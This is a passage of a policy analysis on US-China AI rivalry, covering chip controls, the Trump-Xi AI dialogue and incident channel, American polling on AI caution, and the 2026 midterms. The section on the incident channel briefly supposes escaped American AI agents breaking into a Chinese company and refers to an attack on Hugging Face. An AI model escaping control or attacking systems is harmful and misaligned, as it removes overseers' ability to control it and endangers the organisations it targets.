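Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. Amodei's plan is similar. Washington would use chip controls and protection against distillation to widen the lead, and developers would use the extra months to proceed more carefully.

The plan suits the safety advocates and China hawks who together back chip controls, and it requires no agreement with Beijing. Some protections against copying may already be working. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though the company expects copiers to find ways around them.

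But the plan works only if the United States uses its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, since it openly seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligent systems would do what humans want. By December 2026 Washington had tightened the rules on chips, but no federal law limited how fast American developers could advance AI. If that doesn't change, the United States will have widened its lead without using it for safety.

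China can also retaliate. It controls much of the supply of rare earths, metals that the United States needs for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully", and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. If Beijing responded to chip controls by cutting off those components, the controls could unintentionally slow American developers.

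Chinese state media read Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. A *Global Times* editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In a later article, *Global Times* quoted experts who thought that Amodei and Johnson both wanted American dominance and disagreed only about how to keep it. One of them, Ma Jihua, said no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

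Global Times speaks for the Chinese state, but its case was easy to make because Amodei had said openly that he wanted to slow China and widen the American lead. Its experts were less convincing when they treated the safety argument as a pretext, since the attack on Hugging Face did happen and Chinese officials have warned about similar dangers. Ma's claim that no company would slow down is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

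Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out a tension in Amodei's essay, which asks China to cooperate on slowing AI while asking Washington to restrict China's chips. The two requests can be reconciled if Washington might lift the restrictions as part of a deal, but this is much harder if the United States intends to keep its lead whatever China agrees to.

### Limits agreed with Beijing

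If both countries slowed down by the same fraction, the American lead would last as long as the agreement did. This makes an agreement attractive to Washington, but it is also the main obstacle to reaching one. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to hold China back, so that Beijing has a reason to accept a mutual deal.

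Any deal that satisfied Beijing would probably have to let China catch up to some extent. Most hawks would oppose that. A safety advocate might accept it, because two careful countries at the same level could be safer than one careless country in the lead. So the alliance of hawks and safety advocates that supports chip controls might not survive a negotiation in which the United States offered to loosen them.

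Checking compliance would also be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell how capable an AI system is or what a data centre is training. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would defeat an agreement based on counting chips. They think joint safety research has a better chance. It would help whichever country built superintelligence first to keep control of it, and neither would have to reveal how far ahead it was.

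According to Global Times, Amodei told CBS News that his proposal's "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei now proposed that Congress set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, much as the SAFE AI Act would allow, and that Washington keep its export controls and seek safety agreements with China.

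### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese diplomats held their first official talks on AI in 2024, under Biden. When Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, they agreed to hold further exchanges on the technology's risks and benefits, and to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound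 fake.

The two texts use different names but describe the same two commitments, and neither mentions limits on development. The leaders' remarks differed more. Xi stressed human control, while Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, compared the incident channel to the line between the White House and the Kremlin during the Cold War. He noted that most governments have no AI department, so it is not obvious whom to call. A channel could help in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake. The channel would not make such an escape less likely.

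Greer said the September talks did not include advanced chips, the most contested subject, and called them "the crown jewels of American technology." Excluding chips kept export controls in place, but it also meant that Washington was not offering to loosen them, the concession Beijing would probably value most.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This was more specific than the September statements, and slightly surprising because the administration had made its own pre-release reviews voluntary. He also warned that the two countries should "harbour no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

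A day before that summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no public definition of an incident serious enough to report. Without a definition, each side could decide when to stay silent, and a developer that had lost control of its agents would have reason to hope its government would not report it.

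Washington kept tightening the chip rules during the talks, and its limits on renting chips took effect on the day the Shenzhen summit was due to end. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

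## Do voters accept the argument that the race comes first?

Mostly they don't. In polls, most Americans choose caution over speed, even when speed is presented as the way to stay ahead of China. Most also want the United States to lead in AI, but they don't think safety rules should wait until it has won the race. In November 2026 voters gave Democrats large majorities in Congress, and 56% of them called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The evidence links the result to data centres much more clearly than to catastrophic risk or China.

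### Leading is popular when it costs nothing

Estimates of how many Americans care about leading in AI vary widely. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, the figure was 43%.

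The Pew and Gallup results are closer than they look. In Pew's survey, 43% called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to Gallup's 79%. Politicians can therefore quote 79% to argue that voters care about the race, or 43% to argue the opposite, even though the two surveys found similar opinions.

Fewer Americans prioritise competing with China than keeping AI under human control or protecting workers. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from 24 to 28 September 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too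 fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats rated American leadership as extremely or very important.

Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% thought the United States was ahead, and a third were unsure. The public is more pessimistic than the testers, who put the best Chinese models months behind.

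### When caution has a price

None of those questions required people to give up one goal for another, but several other polls asked them to choose between caution and speed. Two from 2025 appear in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Swartz describes an April 2026 survey by his own polling firm, Change Research, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A Politico poll, covered in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in September, soon after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

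| Poll | Date and sample | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris (Axios) | Published May 2025, Americans | Create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if that delays breakthroughs: 77% | Develop it quickly, even at the price of mistakes: 23% |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
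| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the United States may cede its lead to China: a majority | Less strict rules: a minority |
| Politico (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks: 48% | Continue: 31% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Make companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development: 86% | Oppose this: 9% |

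Support for caution ranges from 48% to 86%, mostly because some questions propose stricter measures than others. Few people object to meeting independent standards, because that sounds modest, but fewer than half supported a pause, which is a drastic step.

The choice of answers also affects a poll's results. Quinnipiac also asked about the pace of development and gave people four options. Of those polled, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's question, as The Blaze reports it, gave people a choice between pausing and continuing. Some people who would have settled for a slowdown probably chose the pause because there was no milder option.

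Mentioning China seems to make little difference. As reported, the Axios Harris question did not mention China, and 77% chose the cautious answer. Fox gave staying ahead of China as the reason to go fast, and about 80% still preferred to be careful. The comparison is rough because the surveys were seven months apart and worded their questions differently. Fox also didn't tell voters that the United States might lose its lead by being careful.

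When Change Research presented voters with the argument that the race comes first, a majority still wanted stricter rules, though that could mean any share above half. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 registered voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally.

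In the March survey, majorities also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development. Those voters wanted both to restrict China and to regulate American companies. Many safety advocates support this combination, while people who make the race argument present the two as alternatives.

A poll that safety advocates like to cite has the least careful wording. The AI Policy Institute, which wants stronger regulation, surveyed 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication that takes the same side. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% favoured mandatory safety measures together with approval from a government board before release, 7% preferred no regulation, and the rest were unsure. Someone who wanted companies to publish safety plans but not wait for approval had no suitable answer. The poll is therefore weak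 evidence that three-quarters of Americans want approval before release, though it is good evidence that few want no rules.

### Does the race argument change minds?

The AI Policy Institute ran its poll from 19 to 21 January 2025, before most Americans had heard of R1. An earlier poll, which TIME reported before R1's release, found that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without domestic rules. The later polls had similar results, so the arrival of strong Chinese models does not seem to have persuaded the public that the race comes first.

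America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested the argument more directly before 2025. It asked voters how fast the United States should develop AI, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, but half of the voters still preferred limits.

The argument therefore moved about one voter in seven. That is a large effect for a single prompt, but the argument may move fewer voters outside a survey. Respondents heard the same question twice, with a warning about China in between, so they could guess which way the pollster expected them to move. They also heard no reply to the warning.

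A pollster could test this better by randomly assigning people to hear the race argument, the argument and a rebuttal, or neither, and then comparing their answers. Even that would not show how well the argument works on members of Congress, who also hear it from donors, companies and intelligence officials.

Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who responded to the September AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press that she did not understand why the United States should be less humane about AI because "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

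### What worries people about AI

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Those who chose people might care more about keeping dangerous models away from criminals than about slowing research, and a freely downloadable Chinese model should worry them more than it worries those who chose AI agents.

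For many people, the more immediate worry is work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said in the AP-NORC poll that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*. Protecting his job would take different policies from testing frontier models for biological weapons or stopping an AI system from escaping. Children's safety is another separate issue, which Doug Fiefia of Utah would leave to the states.

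Opposition to data centres is mostly local. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports their August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults. In the poll, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

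All these worries can make people want tougher treatment of AI companies, so populist critics and safety advocates are often on the same side. But a company could satisfy many of its neighbours by paying for its own electricity and using less water, and then train a more dangerous model in the same building.

### The campaign money

The AI industry spent heavily through *super PACs* on both sides of the argument over regulation. These political groups can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light national rules. Public First, which Anthropic has funded, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

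By early October, super PACs with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races, supporting both Republicans and Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. Newcomer reported in July that Anthropic was doubling its spending with a super PAC that favours regulation. Both the competitiveness camp and the supporters of regulation therefore had a rich company behind them.

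These totals don't show whether voters heard much about China, because super PACs often advertise on whatever subject they think will help their candidate. They also don't show that the money worked. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from AI companies' super PACs. About three in five Republicans said the same.

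That poll came from Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong AI rules and has an interest in making the industry's money look bad. People may also tell a pollster they dislike such money but not know who paid for the advertisements they see. Still, the result is awkward for Anthropic as well as OpenAI, because the question covered super PACs backed by any AI company. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants strict rules, urged his party to refuse all money from AI billionaires.

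### What the 56% can show

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

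The exit poll is good evidence that the subject mattered to many voters, but poor evidence of which policy they wanted. Someone angry about an electricity bill, someone afraid of losing control of AI and someone who wanted more data centres for the jobs could all have given the same answer. The question asked about AI and data centres together, so nobody can tell how much of the 56% came from either. It also did not mention China, so the answers don't show whether voters accepted the race argument, rejected it or never thought about it.

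Voters seemed to care much less about AI in another poll, a July survey by Puck (2026). Only 2% called AI the most important issue facing the country, and another 2% put it second. The attack on Hugging Face became public that month, and the dispute over a slowdown followed in September, so concern may have grown before the election. But most of the difference between the polls probably comes from their questions, since a voter can consider several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important.

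The ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted on a specific policy. Talking Points Memo reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures to limit data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Its survey also found that opponents of data centres favoured the local Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Data centres may therefore have helped Democrats, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether people chose a candidate because of data centres or adopted the candidate's view of them.

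Data centre limits may affect the race with China more than most safety bills would. Few voters gave slowing AI as their reason for supporting the limits, but a company that cannot build in Ohio has to build elsewhere or train with less computing power. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

Voters who wanted limits did not necessarily think Democrats would handle AI better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that before the election 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Fox's December 2025 poll also found voters split on who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A month later, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* reported that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability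 to regulate AI properly.

### Safeguards without losing speed

Soon after the election, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. Its chairs are Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. When an AI system fails or is compromised, they plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence community to work out what happened and advise Congress.

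A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot pass a bill or issue a subpoena, so its influence depends on what its members do in committees. But it gives Republicans a place to support safety rules without appearing to side with Bernie Sanders. Democrats will need some of those Republicans to pass a law.

The polls suggest that Moran has judged his voters well. According to Labow, 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, the same share that told Pew American leadership was extremely or very important. In the Politico poll, 44% of 2024 Trump voters favored a pause and 40% favored continuing. A Republican who promises both safety and speed can appeal to most of these voters, at least until legislators have to choose between the two in a bill. Members of the caucus may find it much harder to agree on limiting the pace of AI development than on reporting accidents.

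The election also brought in Democrats who disagree about how far to restrict AI. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design their own successors. Representative-elect William Lawrence, also from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and called for a pause on AI development. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, prefers fines, whistleblower protections and independently verified safety standards. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants testing, but also a law letting verified AI agents use the main online platforms on consumers' behalf.

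Democrats find it easier to agree on investigating companies. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked on election night that someone would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Schumer promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's handling of chips, which lets Democrats attack Trump for being soft on China while asking for more rules at home.

Democrats have not settled who would write the AI rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee and challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership. Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he had not said whether he wanted such a committee.

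Schumer's record made some supporters of regulation uneasy. In 2023 he held nine closed meetings on AI that gave technology executives unusual access to senators. The report that followed mentioned data centres once. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the secrecy helped stall legislation because neither the press nor the public could see why new laws were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

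Congress moved faster on electricity than on frontier models. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs that data centres impose. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, was among its sponsors.
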